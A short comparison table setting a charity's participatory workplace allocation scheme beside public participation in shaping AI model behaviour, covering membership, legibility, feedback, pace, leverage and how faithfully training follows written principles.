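| Condition | Workplace case | AI model | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | The charity can list the groups affected, though it left out its clients | Users, bystanders, people abroad and people not yet born | A panel can advise, but can't claim that everyone affected has agreed |
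| Legibility | Eight factors that people can picture | Open-ended behaviour and dozens of principles | People can judge particular uses better than general principles |
| Feedback | A pantry reports a bad delivery the same day | Small effects spread over millions of conversations | Participants need the developer's test results and their own ways to report harm |
| Pace | A year for 23 people | A median lead of about seven weeks | A standing panel is more useful than a single survey |
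| Leverage | Workers can stop work together | Users can cancel, writers can license their work jointly, and citizens can vote | Influence depends on organisation or law |
| Execution | The program computes the agreed formula | Training only approximates the written principles | Participants need a say in the tests for release as well as the text |
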